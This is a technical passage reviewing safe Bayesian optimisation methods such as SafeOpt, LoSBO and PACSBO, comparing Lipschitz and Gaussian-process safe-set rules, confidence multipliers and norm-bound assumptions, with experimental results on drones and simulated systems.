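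More tests at the seed hardly enlarge the GP-only safe set. Its radius peaks at about 0.095 lengthscales after about 30 tests, then falls to 0.086 after 10,000, because the multiplier keeps rising even when there is almost nothing left to learn at the seed. If the algorithm kept testing the seed, an input 0.09 lengthscales away would join the safe set within 10 tests and later drop out.

Suppose the inputs lie on a grid spaced 0.2 lengthscales apart, and the true function is $f(x)=0.82\,k(x,p)$, where $p$ lies one lengthscale from the seed. The function is 0.5 at the seed and 0.82 at $p$, and it is above the threshold everywhere. From the seed, the Lipschitz rule certifies the inputs at 0.2 and 0.4 lengthscales, then expands from those until it reaches $p$. If the readings at the seed average about 0.5, the GP-only rule never certifies any input beyond the seed, though it still satisfies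 the safety guarantee in full.

For the drone's limit on angular velocity, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn kernel with a prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a lengthscale of 0.2, and expected margins below 0.1 radians per second. With a multiplier of 2, the value they give for their first experiment, a noise-free measurement of a 0.1 margin would certify controller settings within 0.024 of the measured one. A multiplier of 5.3 would reduce this distance to 0.009, so users of the GP-only rule have a strong incentive to choose a small multiplier.

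The GP-only rule is also more sensitive to the choice of multiplier. In the example with 100 readings, lowering the multiplier from 5.3 to 2 raises the lower bound by 0.03 at the seed and by almost 1 at an untested input 0.3 lengthscales away. The GP-only rule depends on the model's extrapolation to such inputs, while the Lipschitz rule uses the error bar at an input the algorithm can test repeatedly.

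The Lipschitz rule is not always better. In the earlier example with four inputs on a gentle curve, the Gaussian process combined three measurements to certify an input that no single Lipschitz step could reach.

### Using both rules, or an infinite constant

In 2015, Sui and colleagues made two easily confused remarks about certifying inputs by their own error bars. The modified algorithm for which they report a theorem, with $|D|$ in its test count, also keeps the Lipschitz rule. The growth argument therefore holds unchanged, and certifying inputs by their own error bars can only add to the safe set.

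Their other suggestion is to set $L=\infty$, which leaves only the error bars to determine the safe set. They offer this as a practical option and make no convergence claim for it. The theorem would be of little use with $L=\infty$, because no Lipschitz step can then lead from one input to a different one. The reachable set is therefore the seed set, and the benchmark is the best seed. No input qualifies as an expander either, so the algorithm tests only potential maximisers. The safe set may still grow, but only as a side effect of looking for good inputs.

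Whether that is enough depends on the problem. Bottero and colleagues tested a similar strategy, which searched for the best input inside the GP-only safe set without trying to enlarge the set. On 50 random functions, each used as both performance and constraint, the strategy did about as well as SafeOpt, because performance often looked promising at the edge of the safe set. It did very poorly when they drew the constraint independently of performance.

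### Measuring distance with the kernel

There is a way to avoid choosing $L$ without giving up expansion steps. The kernel defines its own distance between inputs,

$$d_k(x,x')=\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')} ,$$

and every function in the kernel's space satisfies

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\;\le\;\lVert f\rVert_k\,d_k(x,x') .$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to $f$ and the difference of the two kernel functions $k(\cdot,x)-k(\cdot,x')$. A certified input $x$ can therefore certify $x'$ if

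$$\ell_t(x)-B\,d_k(x,x')\ge h .$$

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* uses this rule and proves that it is safe, but leaves optimality to future work. Optimality is difficult to prove because its algorithm also estimates $B$ from the data, so the length of a step can change during the run.

With a fixed and correct $B$, the 2015 convergence theorem of Sui and colleagues applies without a new proof. The theorem is stated for a function that is Lipschitz with respect to *some* distance on the inputs, and every function with norm at most $B$ has Lipschitz constant $B$ under the kernel distance. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses this approach to give both a safety and an optimality guarantee, although the number of tests may not be finite because of its unusual error bars. The paper argues that the GP-only rule removes the need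 for $L$ but loses exploration guarantees, whereas the kernel distance removes that need and keeps the guarantees.

The new benchmark has the same form as the old one: the best input reachable by repeated steps, with $B\,d_k$ in place of $L\,d$. The two can be compared directly. For the squared exponential kernel, $d_k$ is never larger than $d/\ell$, so kernel steps are at least as long as Lipschitz steps with $L=B/\ell$, and the benchmark is at least as high for every $\epsilon$. With the numbers above, the differences are small:

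| Rule | One exact reading of 1, $B=b=2$ | 100 noisy readings averaging 0.5, $B=1$, $b=5.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| GP-only | 0.47 lengthscales | 0.09 lengthscales |
| Lipschitz, $L=B/\ell$ | 0.50 lengthscales | 0.45 lengthscales |
| Kernel distance | 0.52 lengthscales | 0.46 lengthscales |

(In the first column, the norm bound and the reading together guarantee safety out to 0.54 lengthscales, so all three rules fall somewhat short of what the user's assumptions allow.)

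The old benchmark could be the higher one if the user knows more about $f$ than its norm. For example, the function $0.82\,k(x,p)$ never changes faster than $0.5/\ell$, but $B=1$ only implies a limit of $1/\ell$. A user who knew the smaller limit could take steps twice as long with the ordinary Lipschitz rule.

The kernel distance is especially useful as an alternative to a Lipschitz constant when the kernel is rough. Functions in the space of the exponential kernel $e^{-d/\ell}$ can be infinitely steep at a point, so on a continuous domain the norm bound doesn't imply any finite $L$. The kernel distance can still certify points as safe, but in shorter steps. With $B=2$, an exact reading of 1 certifies points up to 0.13 lengthscales away.

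Without a Lipschitz constant $L$, the algorithm relies on $B$ for both the width of the error bars and the length of the steps. If the true norm is 4 and the user enters 2, an exact reading of 1 certifies inputs up to 0.52 lengthscales away, while the correct norm would allow only 0.25. A separately known $L$ would have kept the steps valid. In the scenario-programming paper, the algorithm started from a single safe setting and tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm for 200 iterations without a violation. However, the team set every norm to 1, which was a guess for the arm.

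### What the GP-only rule can still guarantee

The kernel distance also makes it possible to say how far the GP-only rule must expand. The posterior standard deviation cannot change faster than the kernel distance, so $\sigma(x)\le\sigma(z)+d_k(z,x)$. If coverage holds, the lower end of the bar at an untested $x$ is at least $f(x)-2b\,\sigma(x)$. Combining this with the norm bound on $f$ gives

$$\mu(x)-b\,\sigma(x)\;\ge\; f(z)-2b\,\sigma(z)-(B+2b)\,d_k(z,x) .$$

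Once the error bar at $z$ is at most $\epsilon$ wide, the algorithm certifies as safe every $x$ with $f(z)-\epsilon-(B+2b)\,d_k(z,x)\ge h$. This is an ordinary reachability step with $B+2b$ in place of $B$.

A convergence guarantee is therefore available for an algorithm that keeps old certificates and always tests the input with the widest bar in the *whole* safe set. This algorithm does not need to identify expanders. Its benchmark is lower than the kernel-distance rule's for the same $\epsilon$ because its steps are shorter, by a factor of about 12 in kernel distance when $B=1$ and $b=5.3$. The factor was about five in the worked example, so the inequality is pessimistic. The algorithm also tests inputs that neither expand the safe set nor compete for the maximum.

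Shorter steps matter less on a fine grid, where a step only has to reach the next input. With these numbers and $\epsilon=0.1$, a spacing of 0.03 lengthscales is enough wherever $f$ is at least 0.5 above the threshold. To cross a region where the margin is 0.15, the spacing has to be about 0.004 lengthscales. At that spacing, the drone's search range of 14 lengthscales in each of two gains would contain more than ten million inputs. The multiplier also rises during the run, so a grid that is fine enough at the start may later be too coarse.

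### A reachable set defined by the Gaussian process

Bottero and colleagues instead change the benchmark to suit the GP-only rule. Their algorithm, Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration, has no expanders. The model gives each input $z$ a probability of being safe, and the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome measures the uncertainty about whether $z$ is safe. The entropy is highest, at 0.69 nats, when the posterior mean is exactly at the threshold. The algorithm tests the certified input $x$ whose measurement is expected to reduce this entropy the most at some $z$ anywhere in the domain. A companion algorithm for optimisation also calculates how much each test would reveal about the best safe value, and runs the test that is most informative by either measure.

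The reachable set is built from posteriors instead of Lipschitz steps. A posterior is *well behaved* if its error bars have contained the true constraint at every input after every measurement. For a set $S$ of certified inputs, the operator $R_\epsilon(S)$ contains the inputs that every well-behaved posterior would certify once the half-width of its error bars is at most $\epsilon$ throughout $S$. Applying the operator repeatedly from the seed $x_0$ gives the new reachable set, and the best input in that set sets the new benchmark.

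With this definition, the missing growth step follows almost immediately. If the coverage event occurs, the algorithm's posterior is well behaved. Once its bars are narrow enough across the safe set, it is one of the posteriors the definition ranges over, so it must have certified everything in the reachable set. The rest of the proof shows that the bars do become narrow enough. Because $z$ may lie inside the safe set, the algorithm keeps learning about certified inputs when it can learn little about the others.

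For a finite domain, the first convergence theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the safe set contains the new reachable set after $N_S N_\epsilon$ tests. Here $N_S$ is the number of inputs that are truly safe, and $N_\epsilon$ is the smallest $N$ with

$$b_N\,\eta^{-1}\!\left(\frac{C\,\gamma_N}{N}\right)\le\epsilon ,$$

where $C$ depends on the noise. The function $\eta$ describes how much the algorithm is sure to learn when the largest posterior variance in the safe set is $v$. In the appendix it contains the factor $\exp\!\big(-4b^2/(\pi\ln 2\cdot v)\big)$.

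With a constant multiplier of 2, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\epsilon=0.1$, that factor pushes the test count $N_\epsilon$ above $10^{60}$. The bound is so large because an input can be almost certainly safe while the function's value there is still uncertain. Measuring that value more precisely then yields almost no information about safety, and the proof has to cover the worst such case. In simulation the algorithm did well within 100 tests, so the theorem is best read as a statement that exploration eventually succeeds.

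If the multiplier grows during the run, a finite $N_\epsilon$ may not exist. Bottero and colleagues say only that one is possible, and support this with a plotted example. On a finite domain, their multiplier grows at least on the order of $\sqrt{\ln N}$, so the exponential factor eventually falls faster than $1/N$. The condition therefore fails for all sufficiently large $N$ and can hold only at smaller $N$, if at all.

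The definition of the reachable set has a related problem. The set contains only inputs that *every* well-behaved posterior would certify, and those posteriors can be based on any data set, including one with an enormous number of tests at a distant input. After that many tests, a growing multiplier is so large that even exact knowledge of the function's value at the seed cannot certify the seed's neighbour. On a domain many lengthscales wide with the threshold at the prior mean, the reachable set therefore shrinks to the seed alone, and the theorem would guarantee no expansion. Limiting the definition to data sets of a fixed maximum size would avoid this. A constant multiplier would too, but no frequentist theorem guarantees coverage for it.

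Even with a constant multiplier, the new benchmark is neither always stronger nor always weaker than SafeOpt's. Suppose there are only two inputs, 0.49 lengthscales apart, and the function value at the seed is 1, with $B=b=2$. A Lipschitz step with $\epsilon=0$ reaches the second input, but a posterior conditioned only on the seed's value does not certify it, so the new reachable set excludes it. In the four-input example, with a multiplier of 1 and a small enough $\epsilon$, the new set contains the last input and SafeOpt's does not. A user therefore cannot infer which algorithm will find the better setting from guarantees that each comes close to its own reachable optimum.

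The second convergence theorem, for the combined algorithm, is also worded differently from SafeOpt's. It guarantees that after $(N_S+1)N_\epsilon$ tests, the best reachable input $x^*$ is in the safe set and has posterior standard deviation at most $\epsilon$, but it gives no rule for choosing which input to recommend. If we use SafeOpt's rule and recommend the input with the highest lower bound, its value is at least $f(x^*)-2b\epsilon$, provided coverage also holds for the performance function.

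## What happens when the width of the error bars is guessed

Most people who run SafeOpt set $b_t$ to a constant instead of using a valid multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on their drone, Baumann and colleagues used 3 on the Furuta pendulum, and a 2023 successor to their algorithm used 4. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues wrote that every implementation they knew of relied on a rule of thumb like this. The 2015 paper doesn't report its settings, but they infer from its descriptions that it did too. Two years later, Stenger and colleagues still describe a constant, such as 2 or 3, as the choice in most practical applications.

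Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suspect that people guess the width because the older formulas are hard to use. The 2010 bound has very large constants, and the 2017 bound is hard to evaluate. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the second difficulty can be avoided, because the safety guarantee still holds if $\gamma_t$ in the multiplier is replaced with the information the tests have actually provided, which is easy to compute. They nevertheless set the multiplier to 2 in their flight experiments.

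A correct Lipschitz constant doesn't make up for a multiplier that is too small, because every Lipschitz step starts from a lower bound taken from the error bars. Suppose that the kernel is squared exponential, distances are in lengthscales, the threshold is 0 and the true function is

$$f(x) = (1-9.5x)\,e^{-x^2/2} .$$

This function has norm 9.55, and $L=10$ is a correct Lipschitz constant for it. From an exact reading of 1 at the seed, input 0, SafeOpt certifies input 0.1 as safe. With a multiplier of 2, the error bar there runs from 0.80 to 1.19, but the true value is 0.05. SafeOpt then tests this input and reads 0.05. However, its lower bounds never fall, so an implementation that stores the highest lower end still uses 0.80. It then certifies input 0.17, where the true value is −0.61, because $0.80-10\times0.07=0.10$.

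With a valid multiplier of 10, the lower end at 0.1 would have been just below zero, and the algorithm would not have taken the step. (A check for empty intersections would also have caught the error here, since the old and new bars at 0.1 do not overlap.)

### What a constant multiplier promises

Berkenkamp and colleagues defend the constant on the grounds that it roughly limits the probability of failure in each iteration. This limit is rigorous if $f$ really is a random draw from the Gaussian process, the noise is normal with the assumed variance, and the algorithm uses the GP-only safe set. With a multiplier of 2, an input whose lower error bar is at or above the safety threshold then has at most a 2.3% probability of being unsafe, given the data so far. This holds even when the algorithm uses earlier readings to choose the input. The error bars can miss the function at other inputs without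 harm, because only the tested input has to be safe.

Adding up the risks of 30 tests gives an upper limit for a whole run:

| Multiplier | Risk per test, at most | Risk over 30 tests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

So someone who believes the model has a decent argument for 4, and a rather poor one for 2.

The SafeOpt theorem instead gives a guarantee for one fixed function over the whole run. For a fixed function, a constant multiplier doesn't limit the risk per test either. The function in the example above misleads the algorithm in every run, even though its measurements have no noise. The per-iteration guarantee of Tokmak and colleagues doesn't help here, because its proof doesn't carry over to a constant number of posterior standard deviations.

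A multiplier is also hard to judge without the prior standard deviation that goes with it. With exact measurements, a multiplier of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 5 produce the same error bars as a multiplier of 10 and a prior standard deviation of 1. Two teams that both report a multiplier of 2 may therefore be taking very different risks.

### A hundred functions, ten thousand runs each

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often error bars fail when their width is a constant number of standard deviations. To test the error bars alone, they first generated 100 random functions with norm 10 on the interval from 0 to 1, using a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of about 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements at random inputs. They fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the correct kernel and noise variance, and checked whether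 error bars of two standard deviations contained the whole function.

On average, the error bars missed the function at one or more inputs in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average (about 4,450). The bars must therefore have missed some functions in nearly every data set and others in hardly any. We would expect this pattern if the misses depended mainly on the function's shape rather than on noise. For an engineer whose function belongs to the first group, the average greatly understates the risk.

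The test is lenient because it checks the bars only once, after 100 measurements, while the coverage event requires them to hold in every round. But it may be harsh in where it checks them. The preprint describes functions on the interval from −2 to 2 that were measured only between 0 and 1, and reports exactly the same result. If the team did check the bars that far from the data, many of the misses may have occurred where SafeOpt would not have certified anything.

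A miss does not have to cause an unsafe test, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They placed the threshold slightly below each function's average value, which leaves a large part of the range unsafe. The algorithm received a correct Lipschitz constant, 10% above the steepest slope they found. Runs in their main experiments lasted 20 tests, because tests on real hardware are expensive. They compared a constant multiplier of 2 with a valid formula, into which they entered three different norm bounds at $\delta=1\%$:

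| Multiplier | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm understated at 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, correct norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm overstated at 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

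Final performance is the value at the certified input with the highest posterior mean, on a scale where the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

With the constant, 3.95% of all runs tested at least one unsafe input. No function had violations in more than 28.62% of its runs, so at least 14 of the 100 functions must have had some. The team deliberately chose the worst function, which is fair because the theorem guarantees safety for every function that meets its assumptions. That function had 10,000 runs, too many for chance to explain a violation rate of 28.62%.

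In the table, fixing the multiplier at 2 and entering an understated norm into the formula gave almost the same final performance, but the understated norm led to less than a quarter as many violations. The understated norm was therefore the better guess, at least on these functions. It was still not safe, since 1,338 runs (13.38%) failed.

### The price of a valid multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues call the version with the valid formula Real-β-SafeOpt. It combines the original 2015 algorithm, including its Lipschitz constant, with the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, and recomputes that multiplier in each round from the tests made so far. The only novelty they claim is that nobody seems to have run the two together before. If the user's norm bound is correct, Real-β-SafeOpt keeps both the safety and the optimality guarantees.

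With the correct norm, it had no violations in a million runs, while $\delta=1\%$ would have allowed 10,000. It also failed to start exploring in almost a third of them. Why so many? Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and all 20 tests go to the same seed. The lower end of the error bar there is then this far below the centre:

- 0.04 with a constant multiplier of 2
- 0.15 with the formula and a norm of 2.5
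- 0.32 with the formula and a norm of 10
- 0.54 with the formula and a norm of 20.

With a norm bound of 10, SafeOpt therefore cannot certify any neighbour as safe within 20 tests if the seed lies only 0.3 above the threshold. Longer runs would help, but narrowing the error bar at the seed to ±0.1 takes about 207 tests with the valid multiplier, compared with 4 with a multiplier of 2.

Safety alone does not require all of this width. The norm bound is in the formula to cover the error that would remain without noise, and this error is tiny at an input with 20 tests. Even if the function's value at the seed were 10, the model would shrink its estimate by only 0.005, but the formula allows 0.22. An ordinary 99% confidence interval from the same 20 readings would extend 0.06 on each side, although it would be valid for only a single round. Much of the width at a well-tested seed comes from using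 one multiplier for all inputs, which has to be large enough for inputs the algorithm has never tested.

For these 100 functions, there is probably a constant between 2 and the valid multiplier that explores well and causes no violations. But the only way to find it by experiment is to lower the multiplier until a violation occurs, and SafeOpt is meant for systems on which no violation is acceptable. Tuning the constant by trial and error solves an easier problem, in which violations are acceptable. Fiedler and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to fairly compare the performance of Real-β-SafeOpt with that of SafeOpt with a constant multiplier.

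Doubling the norm bound to be cautious also has a drawback, since 68% of runs then never started, up from 30%. Engineers can hardly tell what a cautious value would be anyway. The zero violations in the table depended on a norm bound that the experimenters knew only because they had built the functions themselves.

### A wrong lengthscale

In these experiments the model had the correct kernel. Fiedler and colleagues also ran Real-β-SafeOpt with a wrong one. They generated functions from a Matérn kernel and gave the algorithm one with a lengthscale four times too long. The norm bound was correct for the generating kernel, so the lengthscale was nominally the user's only error.

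The algorithm now tested unsafe inputs, but the paper is inconsistent about how often. It reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average over all functions cannot be higher than the figure for the worst one. The September 2024 journal version repeats both numbers from the preprint. Both are far above the 1% the user asked for.

The norm bound stopped working because a lengthscale that is too long can increase the function's norm. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2 and one input parameter, a lengthscale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8. A function with norm 10 under its own kernel can therefore have a norm of up to 80 under the model's kernel, while the error bars are still calculated for a norm of 10.

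They also tried the opposite error, a lengthscale of 0.2 times the correct one. Performance suffered more than with the long lengthscale. The paper doesn't explain why, but a short lengthscale does make the model learn little about an input from its neighbours. As with the squared exponential kernel earlier, the norm can grow when the lengthscale is shortened too, here by a factor of up to 2.2.

The type of kernel mattered less. When the functions came from a Matérn kernel and the model used a squared exponential kernel with the same lengthscale, they saw essentially no difference in performance. They suspect that getting the lengthscale right matters more than getting the kernel right. One experiment in one dimension is weak evidence for such a general rule, particularly because a squared exponential kernel assumes a much smoother function than a Matérn kernel does.

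*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) independently found the same weakness. In runs of 50 tests, SafeOpt used a kernel bandwidth of 1/14.58 instead of the correct 1/1.69, along with the function's norm under the correct kernel, and violated the safety requirement. The paper notes that a bound on the function's norm under the *model's* kernel would have kept SafeOpt safe, but a user who doesn't know the kernel is wrong has no reason to calculate one.

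The paper's own algorithm adjusts the multiplier with the kind of running correction described earlier for *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*. It kept the share of unsafe tests below the chosen target with either bandwidth. With the wrong bandwidth, it reached about 87.5% of the best possible value, somewhat less than SafeOpt reached by breaking the safety requirement. The algorithm saves the user from guessing the multiplier, but it learns the multiplier from safety violations.

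Wrong kernel settings also led to safety violations on a real system, in a 2019 application cited by Stenger and colleagues. Many teams now choose short lengthscales and keep them fixed during the run. Berkenkamp and colleagues did so because fitting the kernel to data that the algorithm is collecting is known to give poor results, and the error bars may then fail to contain the function. Fixing the kernel avoids that problem, but the engineer must still choose a lengthscale for a function nobody has measured yet.

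### Thirty flights without a violation

The drone flew 30 times with a multiplier of 2 and never used an unsafe setting. If the flights had been independent trials with the same risk, this record would rule out a risk above 9.5% per flight with 95% confidence. But each flight determined which settings the algorithm tried next, so the flights were not independent, and many of them tested settings well inside the safe region.

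The failure probability $\delta$ applies to runs, and the 30 flights were one run. Even on the worst function in the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2 got through 71% of its runs without a violation. A single clean run is therefore about what one would expect whether the method is safe or not. (The team's serious crash, with a different controller, is no better as evidence about the multiplier, because the safety function there failed to measure what made the drone unsafe.)

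The drone run probably stayed safe more because of the kernel than because of the multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed a lengthscale of 0.05, although they expected the score to be roughly quadratic in the two gains, and therefore much smoother than that implies. With a short lengthscale, the error bars widen quickly away from the tested settings, so the algorithm takes small steps. In the earlier calculation for a single exact reading of 1, the GP-only rule reached 0.47 lengthscales with a multiplier of 2 and would reach 0.25 with a multiplier of 4. Halving the lengthscale would therefore shorten the steps about as much as doubling the multiplier.

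The constant was far too small to be a valid multiplier for the model as printed. The paper sets the prior mean to zero and the prior standard deviation to 5% of the initial controller's performance. The value at the seed is then 20 prior standard deviations above the mean, so the function's norm is at least 20, and a frequentist multiplier would have to be larger than the norm. Before the first flight, the true value at the seed lay above the error bar. This error was harmless because it made the algorithm more cautious.

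Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt has worked in many applications. They conclude from these successes and their own results that in practice it produces "cautious behavior" and not hard safety, which may be good enough for many engineers. Showing by experiment, with 95% confidence, that a constant multiplier keeps the risk per run below 1% would require 299 independent runs without a violation. At 30 flights per run, that is almost 9,000 flights, and the result would apply only to the drone, controller and kernel settings tested.

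## Safety guarantees that do not need a known norm bound

SafeOpt needs a valid multiplier to be safe rather than merely cautious, and every valid frequentist multiplier contains the norm bound $B$. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that an engineer could use to derive an upper bound on the norm from what they know about a machine. They conclude that safety should not depend on $B$.

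### Why nobody can supply the number

For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, the norm has a formula in terms of frequencies:

$$\lVert f\rVert_k^2 = c\int \frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)}\,d\omega .$$

Here $\hat f$ and $\hat k$ are the Fourier transforms of $f$ and $k$, and $c$ is a constant. Since $\hat k$ falls towards zero at high frequencies, fast ripples in $f$ add far more to the norm than slow waves of the same height. With one input and a squared exponential kernel, the formula multiplies the squared height of a wave with frequency $\omega$ by $e^{\ell^2\omega^2/2}$.

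A small ripple can have a larger norm than a much taller slow wave. If the wave is ten lengthscales long and the ripple is one lengthscale long and a thousandth as high, the ripple is only 1% as steep and most sensors would miss it, but its norm is about 17 times as large. An engineer may be sure that a drone's score varies gently with a gain and still not know whether the score contains such a ripple.

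Another formula writes the norm as a weighted sum of squared coefficients, but the user would have to know how fast the coefficients shrink. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical case where someone has derived a bound this way from realistic knowledge. They suggest that the problem has received little attention because many other kernel methods never use the bound. Proofs of how fast such a method learns often require only that the norm of $f$ is finite.

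No finite number of measurements gives an upper bound on the norm. Exact values $f_{1:t}$ at $t$ inputs give only a lower bound, $\sqrt{f_{1:t}^\top K_t^{-1} f_{1:t}}$, which is the smallest norm of any function that matches these values. More measurements can raise this lower bound.

The function $(1-9.5x)\,e^{-x^2/2}$ from the last section, which misled SafeOpt when the multiplier was 2, has norm 9.55. The exact reading of 1 at the seed implies only that the norm is at least 1. The next reading, at input 0.1, raises this lower bound to 9.5, but SafeOpt needed $B$ before that reading to decide whether to test input 0.1.

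### Certifying inputs without the Gaussian process

Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It chooses its tests as SafeOpt does and differs only in its rule for adding points to the safe set. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound $E$ on the size of the noise.

Suppose the last test, at $x_{t-1}$, returned $y_{t-1}$. The true value there is at least $y_{t-1}-E$. At another input $x$, it can be lower by at most $L\,d(x_{t-1},x)$. LoSBO certifies $x$ if what remains still clears the threshold:

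$$S_t = S_{t-1}\cup\{\,x\in D : y_{t-1}-E-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\ge h\,\}.$$

The safety proof takes one line. For any input that enters by this rule,

$$f(x)\;\ge\; f(x_{t-1})-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\;\ge\; y_{t-1}-E-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\;\ge\; h .$$

If the seeds are safe and $L$ and $E$ are correct, every test is certain to be safe. The guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$ that could add up over rounds or over a hundred drones.

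The proof does not use the Gaussian process, so the safety guarantee holds even if the kernel is wrong, the user refits the lengthscale during the run, or the user tunes the multiplier $b_t$ for better performance. Fiedler and colleagues also note that the proof allows noise limits that vary between inputs and rounds, and other limits on how fast $f$ can fall with distance.

$L$ does not have to bound how steeply $f$ falls once it is well below the threshold. The proof still works if $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the clipped function $\max(f, h-\eta)$, for some small $\eta>0$. This helps with controllers that become unstable just outside the safe region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system that multiplies its state by $a$ in every step. The system settles down for $a=0.9999$ and diverges for $a=1.0001$. Clipping does not help with $B$, because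 it creates a kink, and on a continuous domain a function with a kink has an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel.

The noise limit $E$ should be chosen as carefully as $L$. If the noise is normally distributed, it has no hard limit, so the guarantee is not certain. If $E$ is four standard deviations, the probability that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than $E$ is at most 0.06%.

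Noise can push a reading at a safe input below the threshold $h$, which may trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ to avoid these false alarms. Every newly certified input then has a true value at least one noise limit above $h$, so no reading there can fall below $h$.

### What LoSBO gives up

LoSBO has no optimality guarantee. SafeOpt's optimality proof relies on narrow error bars at expanders to certify their neighbours. LoSBO certifies neighbours from single readings, so an expander can have a narrow error bar even though all its readings have been too low to certify any new points.

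In the earlier example with eight inputs on a line, the value at input 0.2 is 0.55, and LoSBO needs a lower bound of 0.50 there to certify input 0.3. Suppose the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. With $E=0.1$, LoSBO needs a reading of at least 0.60 at input 0.2, which has a one in four chance of occurring on each test. With $E=0.2$, it needs at least 0.70, but the highest possible reading is 0.65. Expansion then stops permanently, and the best value LoSBO can reach is 0.8 instead of 0.9.

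SafeOpt averages out the noise, so its lower bound can approach the true value. LoSBO's lower bound stays below the true value by at least the amount by which $E$ exceeds the largest noise, so this excess acts like an accuracy $\epsilon$ that further testing never improves.

A multiplier that is too small can also end the search early. If the upper end of the bar at input 0.2 drops below 0.50, the input no longer counts as an expander, and LoSBO may never test it again. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, though they saw none in their experiments. They argue that a user who is unhappy with the result can change the multiplier without making LoSBO unsafe.

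In the experiments described in the last section, LoSBO used a constant multiplier of 2 and had no violations. Its final performance was 90.90%, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt with a valid multiplier and the correct norm. LoSBO failed to start exploring in 0.018% of its runs, compared with almost a third for SafeOpt.

The conditions favoured LoSBO in two ways. The team calculated $L$ from the true function, which an engineer would not know. The noise also never exceeded 0.01, so subtracting $E=0.02$ from a reading made almost no difference on functions with norm 10. The results therefore provide little evidence of how LoSBO performs on noisy systems, where relying on single readings should be the greatest disadvantage.

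*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues that $L$ and the noise limit, like $B$, are usually unknown, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. Stenger and colleagues agree that finding an upper bound on $L$ is not trivial in practice. As with $B$, measurements can't prove that $L$ is large enough, because the function may be steeper between the tested inputs.

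In their 2025 summary, Fiedler and colleagues reply that an engineer can derive $L$ from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. This defence seems fair, because an engineer can at least reason about the steepest effect a gain could plausibly have, and a ripple too small to notice barely changes the answer. The original SafeOpt also needs $L$, so LoSBO drops the norm bound and tightens the assumption about noise. However, LoSBO doesn't help with a score that stays good until the drone crashes, because no useful $L$ exists for it.

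LoSBO's safe set consists of the seeds and a ball around each sufficiently high reading, with radius $(y-E-h)/L$. Fiedler and colleagues also use these balls in a second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, which searches each ball for the input with the highest upper bound. It keeps the safety guarantee and needs no grid, so it can tune more parameters at once. Stenger and colleagues mention that engineers have applied the Lipschitz-based approach to a car's lateral controller.

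### Estimating the norm during the run

Other researchers keep the norm bound but let the algorithm estimate it. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) observed in *PACSBO* that the norm of the posterior mean tends to approach the true norm from below as measurements accumulate. To get an upper estimate, they generated thousands of random functions that fit the measurements, averaged their norms and added a margin for sampling error. For a function with norm 1, the bounds were 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

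Their theorem assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. They admit that this assumption can fail, particularly when the true function has a very large norm and there are few measurements. The theorem also covers only the norm estimate, and they left a safety proof to later work.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* supplies such a proof, with a different way of choosing the bound. In each round the algorithm builds 1,000 random functions of the form

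$$\rho = \sum_{s}\alpha_s\,k(\cdot,x_s),$$

usually with 500 terms. It places the first centres $x_s$ at the tested inputs and chooses their coefficients so that $\rho$ fits the readings, up to simulated noise. It draws the remaining centres at random from the domain and their coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. Then it sorts the 1,000 norms, discards a certain number of the largest and uses the largest remaining one as $B$. (A neural network also predicts the norm and can raise this value, but the guarantee does not depend on it.)

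The guarantee comes from the *scenario approach*, a method from control engineering that replaces an unknown quantity with random samples of it. It assumes that the true norm is another draw from the distribution that produced the 1,000 norms. If the algorithm discards just under 80 of them, then with 99% confidence, the probability that the true norm exceeds the largest remaining one is at most 10%.

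The safety theorem therefore has three risk parameters where SafeOpt has one:

- $\kappa$, set to 1%, is the risk that the 1,000 random functions are an unrepresentative sample.
- $\gamma$, set to 10%, is the risk that the true norm exceeds the bound even if the sample is representative. (It has nothing to do with the information gain $\gamma_t$.)
- $\delta$, set to 1%, is the usual risk from measurement noise.

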